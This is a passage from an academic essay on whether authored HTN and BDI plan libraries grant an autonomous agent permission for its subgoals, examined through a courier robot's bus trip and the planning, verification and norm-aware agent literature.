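Premise 1 provides the act of granting permission, and premise 3 provides the entitlement. Premise 2 is meant to ensure that the permission covers the subgoals in the circumstances where the agent pursues them. If these three premises are true, the robot is authorized to buy the ticket in the bus method. They imply nothing about other subgoals, so the comparison with search needs premise 4 as well as the first three.

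Premise 2 is stronger than the conclusion requires, though. A principal can authorize a type of act without foreseeing each instance, and a strong permission can follow from norms whose author never considered the consequence. The argument would still work if the author had issued a general permission that covered the ticket, but someone would then have to show that the method's content is that broad. Foresight without premise 1 would not be enough, because unexpressed approval does not authorize anything.

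The word "comparable" in premise 4 can be read in two ways, and the argument may shift between them. If implied authority counts as comparable approval, the premise is false of any searched subgoal that is an ordinary part of the errand, such as boarding the bus. If only explicit approval counts, the premise is more plausible, but the conclusion is then only that search lacks *explicit* authorization, and a searched subgoal could still have implied authority.

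The failure of one premise leaves something weaker in place, provided that the other three hold.

| Premise that fails | What one can still conclude about the trip |
|---|---|
| 1. The method expresses permission | The method is evidence that a person with authority considered paying on board acceptable, which may help to establish implied authority |
| 2. The author foresaw and approved the subgoals | Somebody entitled to do so issued a permission, but it covers only what its terms include, perhaps not a fare of $2,000 |
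| 3. The author was entitled to approve them | Somebody reviewed and approved the steps, but not for the firm, which could still adopt the method as its own instruction |
| 4. Searched subgoals lack comparable approval | The firm has authorized the steps in the method, and may have authorized some that the planner finds by itself |

If premises 1 and 3 both fail, the method records a programmer's opinion about how to travel by bus. The opinion may be very good, and following it may be safer than searching, but it would not give the robot any authority.

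Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that the robot must avoid every subgoal it finds by search. A subgoal without an authorization may still be weakly permitted. Excluding it requires a further rule, and von Wright shows that the obvious candidate, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", leads to a contradiction. If the firm had permitted neither hitchhiking nor refraining from hitchhiking, this rule would forbid both, but the robot has to do one or the other. A narrower rule, which forbids only *doing* things without permission, avoids the problem. The firm could give the robot such a rule, but it would be a new prohibition that the firm, or someone entitled to act for it, would have to issue.

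## Whether an authored method expresses permission

The argument's first premise is that writing a method expresses permission for its subgoals. The method for going by bus has three steps and two constraints, and the notation has no mark for permission. The programmer may just have recorded a way of traveling that works. They may also have wanted to direct the planner where to search first, or to rule out all other ways of traveling. The purpose matters when a program searches the operators and finds a plan outside the library, such as hitchhiking.

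| What the author meant by the methods for Travel | What follows when a search finds the hitchhiking plan |
|---|---|
| Know-how: these ways work | The robot has discovered another way to get there, and the methods have no bearing on whether it may use it |
| Search advice: look here first | The plan is a valid solution that the planner would normally have reached late or not at all |
| A limit: only these will do | The plan is not a solution, even though it ends in San Francisco |

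### Know-how

Some methods are clearly know-how. For example, a designer might write down how to connect a Blu-ray player to a television through a third device so that a picture appears. Bratman, Israel and Pollack treated an agent's whole plan library this way, as part of its beliefs about which actions are useful.

In *A Model of Plan Inference*, Pollack also studied the role of such beliefs in conversation, where an observer works out the plan behind what a speaker says. Existing models were built on the assumption that the observer and speaker have identical beliefs about actions. Pollack argued that inference often fails under this assumption, and that a system built on it has no principled way to answer a question that rests on an invalid plan. Pollack instead analyzed plans as mental phenomena and associated the judgment that a plan is invalid with particular discrepancies in belief.

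Suppose the clerk asks a bus station employee when the ten o'clock bus reaches San Francisco, and the employee knows that it only goes as far as Los Angeles. A helpful employee will correct the clerk's belief instead of just saying that the bus never gets there. The employee thinks the plan will fail, which is different from thinking that somebody has forbidden it.

A person can also know a recipe without being allowed to follow it. If the bus method is a recipe, the step Buyticket(bus) shows that the method's author believed passengers who buy tickets get to San Francisco. Hitchhike may be missing from the library because the author didn't think of it or didn't bother to write it down. Premise 1 is false on this reading, although the method may still be evidence of what a normal bus trip involves.

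### Search advice

Drew McDermott's maxim for PDDL was "physics, not advice", and the PDDL manual by Ghallab and colleagues counts the structure of a compound action as physics. For example, the fact that Gobybus consists of its three steps is physics, while a note to prefer the bus when fares are low is advice. The manual has no third category for what somebody permits.

A piece of knowledge is only advice if deleting it doesn't change which plans count as solutions, though the planner may take longer or find a different plan first. If the bus method were advice in this sense, an agent with unlimited time could ignore it and plan from the operators, and nobody would have grounds to object to the result.

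Advice can be valuable without permitting anything. The planner TLPlan uses hand-written rules in temporal logic and abandons any partial plan that breaks one. A rule for the trip might be that a robot on the right bus stays on it until San Francisco. SHOP2 uses methods instead. At the 2002 planning competition, planners with this kind of hand-written knowledge solved more and larger problems than the fully automatic ones did. These results are good evidence that the people who wrote the rules and methods knew where to find solutions, but not that they had authority over anyone's travel, since the results would have been the same without it.

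In practice, a planner may enforce advice as if it were a limit. SHOP lets a designer arrange several methods for one task as a chain:

```
Travel(Phx, SF)
   if some bus runs today:          Gobybus(Phx, SF)
   otherwise, if some train runs:   Gobytrain(Phx, SF)
```

Höller and colleagues explain that a method in such a chain is usable only if its own precondition holds and those of all earlier methods fail. Translating the chain into separate methods therefore means giving the train method an extra precondition, that no bus runs today. Suppose a bus does run but has no free seats, and the boarding operator requires one. The planner cannot complete the bus plan, and it cannot use the train method because a bus is running, so it returns no plan. The designer probably only meant that the planner should try the bus first, but the code rules out the train in this case just as it rules out hitchhiking.

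Höller and colleagues left these chains out of HDDL because they consider them advice for guiding the search. They say people usually write ordinary method preconditions to guide the search too, but they kept those because the feature is so common.

Even when a designer wants a precondition to restrict the agent, it may restrict less than they expect. Planners usually implement a method's precondition as an extra step before the method's other steps. If steps from different tasks may interleave, the planner can insert other steps between this check and the method's first real step. For example, a designer might allow the bus trip only while the robot's battery is full. The planner could check the battery, insert a long errand in Phoenix and then have the robot board the bus with its battery half empty. The planner would accept this plan, although the designer probably meant to rule it out.

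### A limit on acceptable plans

Premise 1 looks strongest if methods are a limit, since an author who decides which plans are acceptable is at least doing something similar to granting permission. Kambhampati and colleagues argue for this reading roughly as follows:

1. Many domains have human experts who are willing to share their planning experience. The acceptability of a planner's solutions may depend on how well the planner uses it.
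2. The domain writer expresses this experience in compound tasks and methods. One can view these as a user's prescriptions about what makes a plan good.
3. An acceptable plan must therefore do more than achieve the goal. One must also be able to parse it, which means grouping its actions into the compound tasks that the writer provided for that goal.
4. Hitchhiking and riding without a ticket fit neither Gobybus nor Gobytrain, so they are unacceptable.
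5. It only makes sense to judge a planner's completeness against the plans that one can parse. A planner that fails to find the hitchhiking plan is not incomplete.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, where "can view" is a modest claim. A tutorial slide titled *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* says that the designer supplies the methods and, equally cautiously, that one can see them as encoding user intent. It also includes the question of whether HTN planning is popular because such methods are easy to obtain. If designers write methods mostly because they already have the knowledge, then know-how explains the practice at least as well as prescription does.

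Step 5 relies on the distinction between a complete planner and a complete set of methods. Let *M* be the set of plans that the methods allow and *D* the set of desirable plans. A planner that never returns the hitchhiking plan can still have *planner completeness*, because that plan is not in *M*, and this is a fair defense of the algorithm. But concluding that hitchhiking is undesirable requires *schema completeness*, *D* ⊆ *M*, which means that the methods allow every desirable plan. Only the people who wrote and checked the methods can vouch for that.

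Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking schema completeness interactively, and they praise Steve Chien's work on a NASA image-processing domain for taking this step seriously. They think most real domains have methods for only some of their parts, so they ask designers to mark the conditions for which the library is exhaustive. If designers have not marked a condition this way, a missing method is weak evidence that anyone objects to the plan.

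This argument also falls short of premise 1, because it supports rejecting plans outside *M*, whereas premise 1 is about the steps of plans inside *M*. If *P* is the set of permitted plans, premise 1 needs something like *M* ⊆ *P*, and neither kind of completeness provides it. For example, the robot that already has a valid ticket and buys another one is following the bus method exactly, but the firm would probably not have approved the second purchase.

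One could argue that methods express permission because they are supposed to contain good plans, and someone who prescribes a good plan presumably also permits it. This is reasonable when the person prescribing has authority over the planned activity. A doctor who prescribes a drug permits the patient to take it, but a textbook that recommends the same drug does not.

A method's purpose matters too. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an agent that wants a train ticket because it collects them. Going by train yields a ticket, and their planner prefers the most general task that achieves a condition. It could therefore send the collector on a pointless journey. To prevent this, they have the domain writer mark the primary effects of compound tasks, much as PDDL does for actions. If At(SF) is the only primary effect of Gobytrain, the planner has to buy the ticket without the trip.

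The older planners Nonlin, O-Plan and SIPE had similar devices, including a slot called "use-only-for". Such a slot is closer to a permission than a bare method is, because somebody has stated what the task may be used for. But the device is meant to avoid needlessly long plans, and the collector would have been entitled to take the train.

### Parsing plans instead of decomposing tasks

A planner can enforce the limit without breaking tasks down, by discarding the partial plans that it cannot parse. Barrett and Weld compiled the methods into a language for search control, so that the planner rejects any extension of a plan that an incremental parser cannot fit into a task.

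For the trip, Getout(bus, SF) could be the last step of the bus method, so the planner can keep it and look for a way to get into the bus. Hitchhike(Phx, SF) matches no part of any method for Travel, so the parser rejects it. Boarding and getting out together achieve the goal, At(SF), but the plan is still unfinished because they match only two of the bus method's three steps.

Barrett and Weld compared parsing with ordinary decomposition and found that neither was always more efficient. They treat methods as a convenient way to reduce search, which is the advice reading. Yet Kambhampati and colleagues cite the same work for their definition of an acceptable plan. The same check therefore has two justifications, and the planner's code does not determine which is right. A planner that can never find the hitchhiking plan has given up completeness for speed if the methods are only there to save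 time, but it has lost nothing if they express the user's intent.

Parsing can also serve as a separate check on a plan from any source. *Parsing-based Approaches for Verification and Recognition of Hierarchical Plans* (Barták, Maillard and Cardoso, 2019) applies it to two problems. Verification takes a complete plan and searches for a task that decomposes into it. Recognition takes only the beginning of a plan and searches for a task that could produce a plan with that beginning. A clerk who sees the robot board a bus could use recognition to infer that it is probably carrying out Gobybus.

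If a verifier of this kind is used to test whether a plan is acceptable, it has to check that the plan parses as the right task, not just as some task in the library. Suppose the library has a task called Evacuate, for use in a flood, with a method that consists of hitchhiking. A hitchhiking plan then parses as Evacuate but not as Travel. Kambhampati and colleagues rule out such a plan for travel by requiring plans to fit the tasks provided for the goal in question. So if authored methods permit anything, they permit it only for a particular task.

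### Rules that come on top of a plan library

BDI systems provide more direct evidence about premise 1, because several have separate rules for the plans in their libraries. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley 2001) describes a framework in which a human supervisor directs a group of agents. The prototype, TIGER, controlled simulated trucks and helicopters that gathered information after a hurricane in Central America. It ran on PRS, the system that controlled the robot Flakey.

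Myers and Morley say that a set of plans defines the activities an agent *can* perform. They assume the plan library covers everything the agent's tasks require, so the supervisor need not supply any knowledge. The supervisor can issue a *permission requirement*, which specifies when an agent must obtain approval before it acts. In one example, an agent needs permission to abandon a survey task with a priority above 3. A *consultation requirement* instead passes a particular decision to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base.

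A permission requirement has two parts. One describes the agent's situation in terms of its beliefs, goals and current activities, and the other describes the class of plans that need approval. For the courier robot, a requirement might look like this:

```
Situation
   Belief:   Carrying(clientpapers)
   Goal:     Travel(Phx, SF)
Plans that need permission
   Feature:  Publictransport
```

The interpreter first finds the applicable plans and ranks them as usual. It then checks the top plan against the requirements and, if one applies, asks the supervisor for permission. If the supervisor refuses, the interpreter tries the next plan, until it finds a permissible one or runs out. The robot would propose the bus to the clerk and, after a refusal, the train. If the clerk refused both, Travel would fail. The robot would never ask about hitchhiking, because the library contains no plan for it.

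Here the library determines what the robot can propose, and the clerk decides which proposals the robot may carry out. The clerk also depends on the designer, because a requirement identifies plans by labels such as "Abandon" or "Publictransport", which someone has to attach beforehand. If the designer labeled the train plan but forgot the bus plan, the robot would take the bus without asking.

Defenders of premise 1 can point to the default in this framework. Myers and Morley assume a "permissive environment", where agents may act without human involvement unless somebody has stated otherwise. The agent may therefore use any library plan that falls under no requirement. But this permission comes from the default. The firm could adopt the opposite default, under which the robot has to ask before every plan, without changing a line of the library. So a plan's being in the library does not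 settle whether the agent may use it without asking.

Supervisors in the same framework can also state *strategy preferences*, which recommend how agents should do their work rather than define what they are permitted to do. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) initially treats these preferences as a filter that removes plans an agent could otherwise use. In its example, the supervisor has told agents to take on medical emergencies that involve more than five people, but every vehicle is busy when one occurs. The only applicable plan is to ignore the emergency, and the filter removes that plan, so the agent has no response.

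The 2002 paper deals with such conflicts by ranking plans instead of filtering them, by dropping some of the guidance, or by changing what the agents are doing so that a better plan becomes available. Dropping guidance is sensible if the guidance was a recommendation. If the clerk prefers the train and no trains are running, the clerk would probably be glad if the robot took the bus, but the robot should not drop a ban on buses in the same way. Myers and Morley say that these conflicts cannot arise with the guidance that governs an agent's autonomy, which includes the permission requirements. Those requirements are therefore better evidence against premise 1, since a supervisor's preference for another plan does not show that the rejected one was forbidden.

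Other researchers have built rules with more explicit normative content. *APIA* (2021) gives BDI agents authorization and obligation policies and a way to reason about whether their actions comply. The paper itself uses the word "authorization", which is unusual in this literature. Agents in the architecture it extends had goals, persistent intentions and activities computed in advance, but they were unaware of whether a policy permitted an action. Evidently an agent can have ready-made activities without any information about permission.

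### An authored plan that breaks the rules

*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, gives an example that is almost the reverse of the trip to San Francisco. An agent has to get to work and can walk, share a ride, drive or use public transport. Its plan for public transport is to go to the station, board the train, wait until it arrives and get off. A norm requires passengers to have a valid ticket or pay a fine, but the plan doesn't include buying a ticket. An agent with only these plans unknowingly breaks the norm whenever it chooses the train.

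Kambhampati and colleagues used ticketless travel as an example of what authored methods exclude, but here an authored plan produces it. If writing a plan permits its steps, then this author permitted the agent to ride without paying, even though the author may not have had the fare rules in mind.

Winikoff and colleagues don't correct the plan by adding a ticket to it. They turn the norm into a goal of its own and connect it to the transport plan at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. The norm's goal has three plans:

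- If the agent is a paying passenger, it can conform by buying a ticket.
- If it is a paying passenger, it can also violate the norm by doing nothing.
- If it is not a paying passenger, it does nothing, because the norm does not apply.

The agent chooses between conforming and violating by comparing their consequences. In the paper's implementation, a ticket costs 1 unit and the anticipated fine is 1.5, which accounts for the chance of not being caught. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, so the agent buys it, while with a factor of 2, it counts as 2, so the agent knowingly rides without one. The agent can also consider both options earlier and decide to drive instead.

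This design is awkward for premise 1 because the library now includes a plan whose purpose is to violate a norm. The designer wrote it deliberately, knowing what it would do. If writing a plan always expressed permission, the designer would have permitted something that the same program represents as a violation.

One could answer that the permission and the prohibition come from different sources. The transport company requires a ticket, while the designer is willing to let the agent risk riding without one. The designer's attitude might fit von Wright's weakest kind of permission, a declaration that one will tolerate an act. But the designer's tolerance does not bind the transport company, and a law firm that rented such a robot would not expect its acceptance of the standard software to authorize fare dodging.

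Keeping norms outside the transport plans also makes the norms easier to change. Winikoff and colleagues show that a designer can exempt children under five, and people over 65 outside peak hours, by editing the definition of a paying passenger. This changes what the agent may do without changing its plans for walking, driving and taking the train.

Some earlier systems used the rules to change which library plans an agent could select. According to Winikoff and colleagues, Meneguzzi and Luck had BDI agents respond to an obligation by adding a goal and to a prohibition by suppressing plans. In such a system, a prohibition on bus travel would stop the robot from using its bus plan while the prohibition applied, but the plan would stay in the library.

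Suppressing an entire plan can rule out more than the norm forbids. The abstract of *BDI reasoning with normative considerations* criticizes earlier architectures for limiting an agent's autonomy more than the norms require. Suppose the firm forbids the robot to pay in cash, and the bus plan leaves the means of payment open. Disabling the plan would also prevent the robot from taking the bus and paying by card, which the firm does not forbid. So whether a plan is suppressed or available does not establish whether it is forbidden or permitted.

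### Whether the permission could be revocable

The obvious reply to these systems is that people often withdraw permissions. If the firm bans bus travel in March, the robot's trips in February may still have been permitted. On this view, a method gives the agent a standing permission that lasts until somebody with the right to restrict it does so. The bans in Meneguzzi and Luck's system would then show only that the permission given by a method in the library can later be restricted, which is consistent with premise 1.

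I think of the reply as correct about later bans.

This view has more trouble with a requirement to ask first that has been in force since before the robot's first trip. The robot was never free to take the bus without asking, so there was no permission to withdraw. If the method is instead read as a conditional permission that takes effect once the clerk agrees, the robot's permission would come entirely from the clerk's agreement, and the method would only supply an option to ask about.

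The ticketless train plan raises a similar problem. The fare rule applied from the start, and the plan's author had no power to waive it. At most, the author consented to the ride on their own behalf.

In many cases, no experiment on the robot could show whether a ban withdrew a permission or restricted something nobody had permitted, because either way the robot takes the bus before the ban and stops afterwards. The answer depends on facts outside the program, such as what the programmer was asked to write and what the firm was told about it. If the programmer copied the bus method from the firm's travel policy, the firm permitted its steps through the policy, and the method only records that permission. If the programmer wrote down how people usually take buses, the method records know-how.

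The firm could also adopt a library as a source of permission. Its rental contract might let the robot use any method in its library unless the clerk objects. Premise 1 would then be true in effect, and the permission would be revocable, as the reply requires. The permission would also cover methods that the manufacturer adds in the next software update, whose steps nobody at the firm has seen.

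## Whether a library's author foresaw its subgoals and could approve them

The programmer who wrote the steps in a software update has seen them, even if nobody at the law firm has. Premise 2 of the argument, that a method's author foresaw and approved its subgoals, relies on this. Premise 3 is that the author was entitled to approve them for the principal.

The author foresaw that a robot going by bus would buy a ticket, because that step is in the method. But authors usually write methods one at a time, and an agent then fills in the methods' variables, nests the methods inside one another and switches between them when something fails.

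The bus method, for example, would normally be a template, Gobybus(*x*, *y*). If the manufacturer's map has 100 cities, the template covers 9,900 trips, and the programmer probably had only a few in mind. Some of the rest might cross a border where customs officers can open the robot's bag. The programmer may never have considered whether a robot carrying clients' papers should make those trips.

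Recursive methods are harder to foresee. Suppose the programmer adds a rule for changing buses:

```
Travel(x, z)  →  Gobybus(x, y), Travel(y, z)
```

The rule is sensible, but it doesn't require *y* to lie between *x* and *z*. A planner could route the robot from Phoenix to San Francisco through Miami, and every step would come from a method the programmer had approved.

### Counting what a BDI program can do

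Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many sequences of actions a BDI program can produce. They did this to study testing, but their results also show how much a program's author would have to foresee.

They represent a plan library as a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into its subgoals. A goal is achieved if any one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals are achieved. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that every goal has *j* applicable plans, that every plan above the lowest layer has *k* subgoals, and that there are *d* layers of goals.

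Suppose first that no action ever fails. Let *n*(*g*_d) be the number of ways to achieve a goal at the top of *d* layers, and *n*(*p*_d) the number of ways to carry out a plan with *d* layers of goals below it. Then:

- *n*(*p*₀) = 1, because a plan without subgoals is just a fixed sequence of actions.
- *n*(*g*_d) = *j* · *n*(*p*_{d−1}), because the agent picks one of *j* plans.
- *n*(*p*_d) = *n*(*g*_d)^*k*, because the agent achieves *k* subgoals and its choices for each are independent.

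Putting these together gives, for *k* > 1,

*n*(*g*_d) = *j*^((*k*^*d* − 1)/(*k* − 1)).

With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and three layers, the exponent is (8 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 7, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to achieve the top goal. The tree contains 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions. An author could probably read a library of this size in one sitting and might even check all 128 ways.

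The numbers become much larger once actions can fail and the agent responds by trying another plan. The trip to San Francisco has few enough outcomes to count by hand. Going by bus or by train takes three actions, so each can succeed in one way and fail in three.

- The robot can succeed with its first choice in 2 ways. It can also fail with its first choice and succeed with the other, in 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 ways.
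- It can fail with both, in either order, in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways.

Four short library plans therefore produce 26 possible behaviors. For larger trees, with one action before, after and between the subgoals of each plan, Winikoff and Cranefield computed the following numbers:

| Tree | Actions in the tree | Ways to succeed if nothing fails | Ways to succeed with recovery | Ways to fail with recovery |
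|---|---|---|---|---|
| *j* = *k* = 2, *d* = 3 | 62 | 128 | about 6.33 × 10¹² | about 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| *j* = *k* = 3, *d* = 3 | 363 | 1,594,323 | about 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | about 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

Nobody can look through 10¹³ sequences, let alone 10¹⁰⁷. Winikoff and Cranefield, who specialize in such systems, write that failure handling had a much larger effect than they expected. They also quote an earlier report by Munroe and colleagues that agent-based systems "explore realms of behaviour outside people's expectations and often yield surprises".

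Real libraries are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analyzed a system that Daimler had built to manage business processes. Its tree has 57 goals. Without failures, there are 294,912 ways to succeed. With recovery, there are about 10¹² if each of the lowest plans has one action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each has four.

One could object that most of these sequences require implausibly many failed actions, and this is partly true. In a smaller tree, with two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and two layers, only 426 of the 2,946 behaviors involve two or fewer failed actions, and only 8 involve none. An author who ignored unlikely cases would have much less to think about.

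Some sequences may also be impossible. The count assumes that every plan stays applicable, so in four of the eight ways to succeed at the trip, the robot boards the bus or the train, fails at one of two later steps and then takes the other vehicle from Phoenix. One of these four happens when the bus breaks down before leaving Phoenix and the robot takes the train, ending up with two tickets. A programmer would be tempted to dismiss this case along with the other three, because a robot on a bus can't board a train.

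Turning recovery off would make the program's behavior easier to foresee, but it would make the program much less useful. For the larger tree in the table, if each action has a 5% chance of failing, the agent fails to achieve its goal 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% of the time with it.

Foreseeing that a plan will succeed is also different from approving of what it does. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, an agent that controls traffic achieves one of its goals by turning every light at an intersection green, so the execution is successful even though the behavior is wrong.

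These results refute premise 2 if it means that the author foresaw every sequence the agent might carry out. They count less against it if the author only had to foresee a general fact about all the sequences. The programmer can tell from the four library plans that none of the 26 behaviors includes hitchhiking, without listing the behaviors. The two tickets are harder to notice because neither the bus plan nor the train plan contains more than one.

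### Recognizing a plan afterwards

An author who cannot foresee every plan might still be able to check that a finished one follows from the methods. A program can easily check a STRIPS plan by going through the actions in order, testing their preconditions, and testing whether the goal holds at the end. A program can also always determine whether an HTN plan follows from the methods, but this may take a long time.

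*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proved that this problem is NP-complete, even if the plan is given as a sequence that the agent can execute. A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem into a plan to be verified. Suppose a region has *n* towns and *m* roads, and somebody wants to choose *k* towns so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. The plan to be verified contains *m* copies of an action for each town. The methods break the initial task down into three kinds of subtasks, which may be interleaved in any order:

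- Each road has a task that becomes one action for a town at either end of the road.
- There are *n* − *k* blocking tasks, and each becomes all *m* actions for a single town.
- Filler tasks become any single action, and there are just enough of them to account for the rest of the plan.

A blocked town has no actions left for the road tasks, so every road task must use an action from one of the *k* other towns. The plan therefore follows from the methods exactly when a suitable choice of towns exists. A program that could quickly verify every HTN plan could also quickly solve every problem of this kind.

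Verification is difficult because of the interleaving. If each method's subtasks have a fixed order, as in the trip, verification works like parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar and takes polynomial time. A planner can also keep a complete record of which methods it applied and which step of the plan each task became, so that anyone can retrace the decomposition quickly.

Without such a record, a designer who lets tasks interleave may thus be unable to tell whether their own methods allow a given plan. It would be odd to say that the designer had foreseen that particular plan. Even with a record, the check shows only that the plan follows from the methods, which is also true of the trip through Miami.

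### Checking a library before anyone uses it

Authors can also use tools to find problems in a library in advance. *Knowledge Acquisition, Validation, and Maintenance in a Planning System* (Chien, 1996) describes such tools for a planner at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that wrote scripts for processing spacecraft images. The planner first broke a request down with authored rules, then worked out the details with ordinary operators.

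Chien distinguished two symptoms of a faulty library. The planner may produce a plan that doesn't achieve the goals, or it may find no plan for a problem that an expert considers solvable. Chien's group found the second symptom much harder to debug because there is no faulty plan to examine. They built two kinds of tools for it.

*Static analysis* checks whether the library covers every combination of goals that a user is allowed to request. *Completion analysis* runs the planner again but lets it assume one or two conditions are true. If the planner succeeds by assuming a particular condition, the error is probably in the part of the library that should achieve it. In one case, the user traced a failure back through four operators this way and found a condition with the wrong kind of argument.

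To measure the benefit, Chien's group took 22 problems that an expert had raised in one week and randomly chose 11 to debug with the tools. The tools applied to 7 of these, which took an average of 10 minutes each. The group judged afterwards that the tools would have helped with 6 of the other 11, and those 6 had taken an average of 43 minutes each. The sample is small, and the people who built the tools also judged where they applied, but the difference is large.

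The tools mostly detect missing plans, whereas premise 2 is about the plans a library produces. If the courier robot could not leave Phoenix, completion analysis might show that it could leave if it had money. The analysis would not show that a robot with a valid ticket buys another one, because the planner finds a plan and so reports no problem. Similarly, Chien's system automatically filed a bug report when it found no plan for a valid request, but a user had to notice and report an incorrect plan.

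Another kind of check compares each method with a description of what its task should accomplish. In standard HTN planning, the task Gobybus is only a name, and a designer could attach any steps to it. Some planners let the designer give a compound task its own preconditions and effects, such as At(Phx) and At(SF). *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the rules researchers had proposed for deciding whether a method properly implements such a description.

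The weakest rule they discuss requires only that each stated precondition and effect appear somewhere among the method's steps. Suppose the designer states that Gobybus leaves the robot in San Francisco with a ticket it can submit for reimbursement, but the driver collects tickets at the exit. Buying the ticket gives the robot a ticket and getting out puts it in San Francisco, so the method passes even though the robot never has a ticket while in San Francisco.

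A stricter rule, which Bercher and colleagues adapted from Biundo and Schattenberg, requires the stated effects to hold at the same time after the method's last step. This rule detects the missing ticket. But for any compound tasks within the method, it uses only their stated effects. For example, a method meant to leave the robot in San Francisco with cash might have it withdraw cash and then perform Gobybus. If Gobybus's only stated effect is the arrival, the method passes even if the fare uses up all the cash.

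Yang's rule requires, among other things, that no later step undo a stated effect. A rule by Young and colleagues requires that a task's preconditions contribute to its effects through a chain of steps. Bercher and colleagues show that whether a plan exists remains undecidable in general under every rule they analyze.

Rules like these let an author rely on a task's description, at least for the effects it states, instead of examining every way to perform the task. But the author cannot tell from the rules whether the steps are acceptable. A method that reduces Travel(Phx, SF) to Hitchhike(Phx, SF) satisfies all the rules, since hitchhiking starts in Phoenix and ends in San Francisco.

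### The reply from model checking

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that a program can check the 10¹³ sequences, so nobody needs to look at them. A *model checker* takes a program and a property and systematically explores the states the program can reach. It either confirms that the property always holds or returns a sequence of events that violates it. It can also merge sequences that lead to the same state, so checking takes less work than the number of sequences suggests.

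Researchers have built such tools for BDI agents. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) describes plans to extend one agent language, Gwendolen, which belongs to a framework for model checking agent programs. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) is about expressing what BDI agents can bring about with their plan libraries. For the trip, a programmer might want to verify

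□(Done(Getout(bus, SF)) → Have(busticket)),

where □ means "always". In words, whenever the robot has just got out of the bus in San Francisco, it has a ticket.

If the checker confirms the ticket property, the property holds for every behavior of the program in the model, including those the author never imagined. Testing a sample of behaviors cannot establish as much. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield thought that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real applications, but that was a judgment about the tools of the time and does not affect what a completed verification establishes.

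The result depends on the model, though. If the model assumes that a bus always leaves once the robot has boarded, the checker will never test for the breakdown in Phoenix. The result also depends on which properties the programmer thought to verify. Verifying that the robot never rides without a ticket doesn't show whether it ever buys two. That would take a second property, and a programmer who thought to verify it would already have foreseen the problem.

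Model checking can therefore support a weaker version of premise 2, in which the author approves any behavior with certain properties and then verifies that all the library's behaviors have them. Such a general approval can cover acts the author never considered. It would still have to come from someone with the authority to give it. It would also apply to any plan with the same properties, whatever its source, unless it were limited to plans from the library.

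In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, the library contains the "standard operational knowledge of the domain", and each rule states that a plan is reasonable for a goal under certain conditions. A proof about a library shows what an agent following its rules can do, whoever wrote them.

### Where libraries come from

Premise 3 concerns the author's standing, which varies a great deal between libraries.

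The malfunction procedures in PRS have among the strongest claims to being authorized. NASA had written procedures for astronauts and flight controllers to use for malfunctions in the space shuttle's steering jets, and researchers translated them into PRS plans. NASA was responsible for the shuttle and could decide how people should respond to a leaking valve. If it assigned a program to handle such faults using these procedures, it would be hard to deny that the steps were authorized.

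That authorization would come from NASA's decision to use the program, however, not from translating the procedures. NASA had approved the originals for trained people, who might notice when a step made no sense in the circumstances. A translator can also introduce mistakes. So NASA would have good reason to review the PRS plans separately before relying on them.

HICAP, an interactive planner that Héctor Muñoz-Avila, David Aha and colleagues described in 1999, helped military planners prepare to evacuate civilians from dangerous places. Its general tasks came from military doctrine, and its users worked out the details with help from records of earlier operations. Doctrine carries authority because the armed forces issue it to their own members. But it leaves room for judgment, and it describes how to carry out an evacuation without ordering one.

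Chien's image-processing library came partly from the analysts who did the work, who explained how they classified problems and broke them down. Chien reports that the decomposition rules represented their approach very naturally. An analyst who then requests a script from the planner is roughly both an author and a user of the rules. The analysts had good reason to accept the rules, and their employer had already entrusted them with the task.

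The courier robot's bus method has a much weaker claim to being authorized. The programmer may have taken a bus a few times and written down what passengers usually do. The method may be an excellent guess, but the law firm never asked for it, and the programmer has no authority over the firm's papers or money. As with the procedures from NASA, the firm could adopt the method, for example through the rental contract.

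Some methods have no author. HTN-Maker, which Chad Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Ugur Kuter presented in 2008, learns methods from example plans, the initial state for each plan, and a list of tasks that somebody has annotated with preconditions and effects. The program looks for parts of a plan that bring about a task's effects and builds methods from them.

Suppose somebody annotates Travel(Phx, SF) with the precondition At(Phx) and the effect At(SF), then supplies examples from a means-ends planner that favors short plans. The examples show hitchhiking, so HTN-Maker could learn a method that reduces Travel to Hitchhike, and the library would then contain a subgoal that a search had found. People chose the examples and wrote the annotations, but nobody wrote or approved the method. The same can be true of methods proposed by a language model. A person with the right authority could review such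 methods before anyone used them and give the approval that an author might otherwise have given.

An HTN planner treats all these methods alike. The formal definition of a method has no place to record who wrote it or on whose behalf. Chien's rules include a slot for notes, which the planner uses to make its finished plans easier for analysts to understand. A designer could use a similar slot to record who had approved a rule, but the record would have an effect only if the planner or a person checked it before the rule was used.

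### Authority from the task assigner

One planner, O-Plan from the University of Edinburgh, did represent authority explicitly and by that name. It divides the work among an agent that assigns tasks, one that plans and one that executes the plans. *Authority Management* (Tate, 1993) proposed that the task assigner should tell the other two how far they may go in planning and execution. The main aim was to improve coordination between agents that operate independently.

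The proposal uses three concepts to specify what an authorization covers:

- A *plan option* is one way of approaching a task, with its own requirements and assumptions. The task assigner can create several and compare them.
- A *phase* is a part of the task, such as moving troops to where they are needed.
- A *level* is a degree of detail in the plan.

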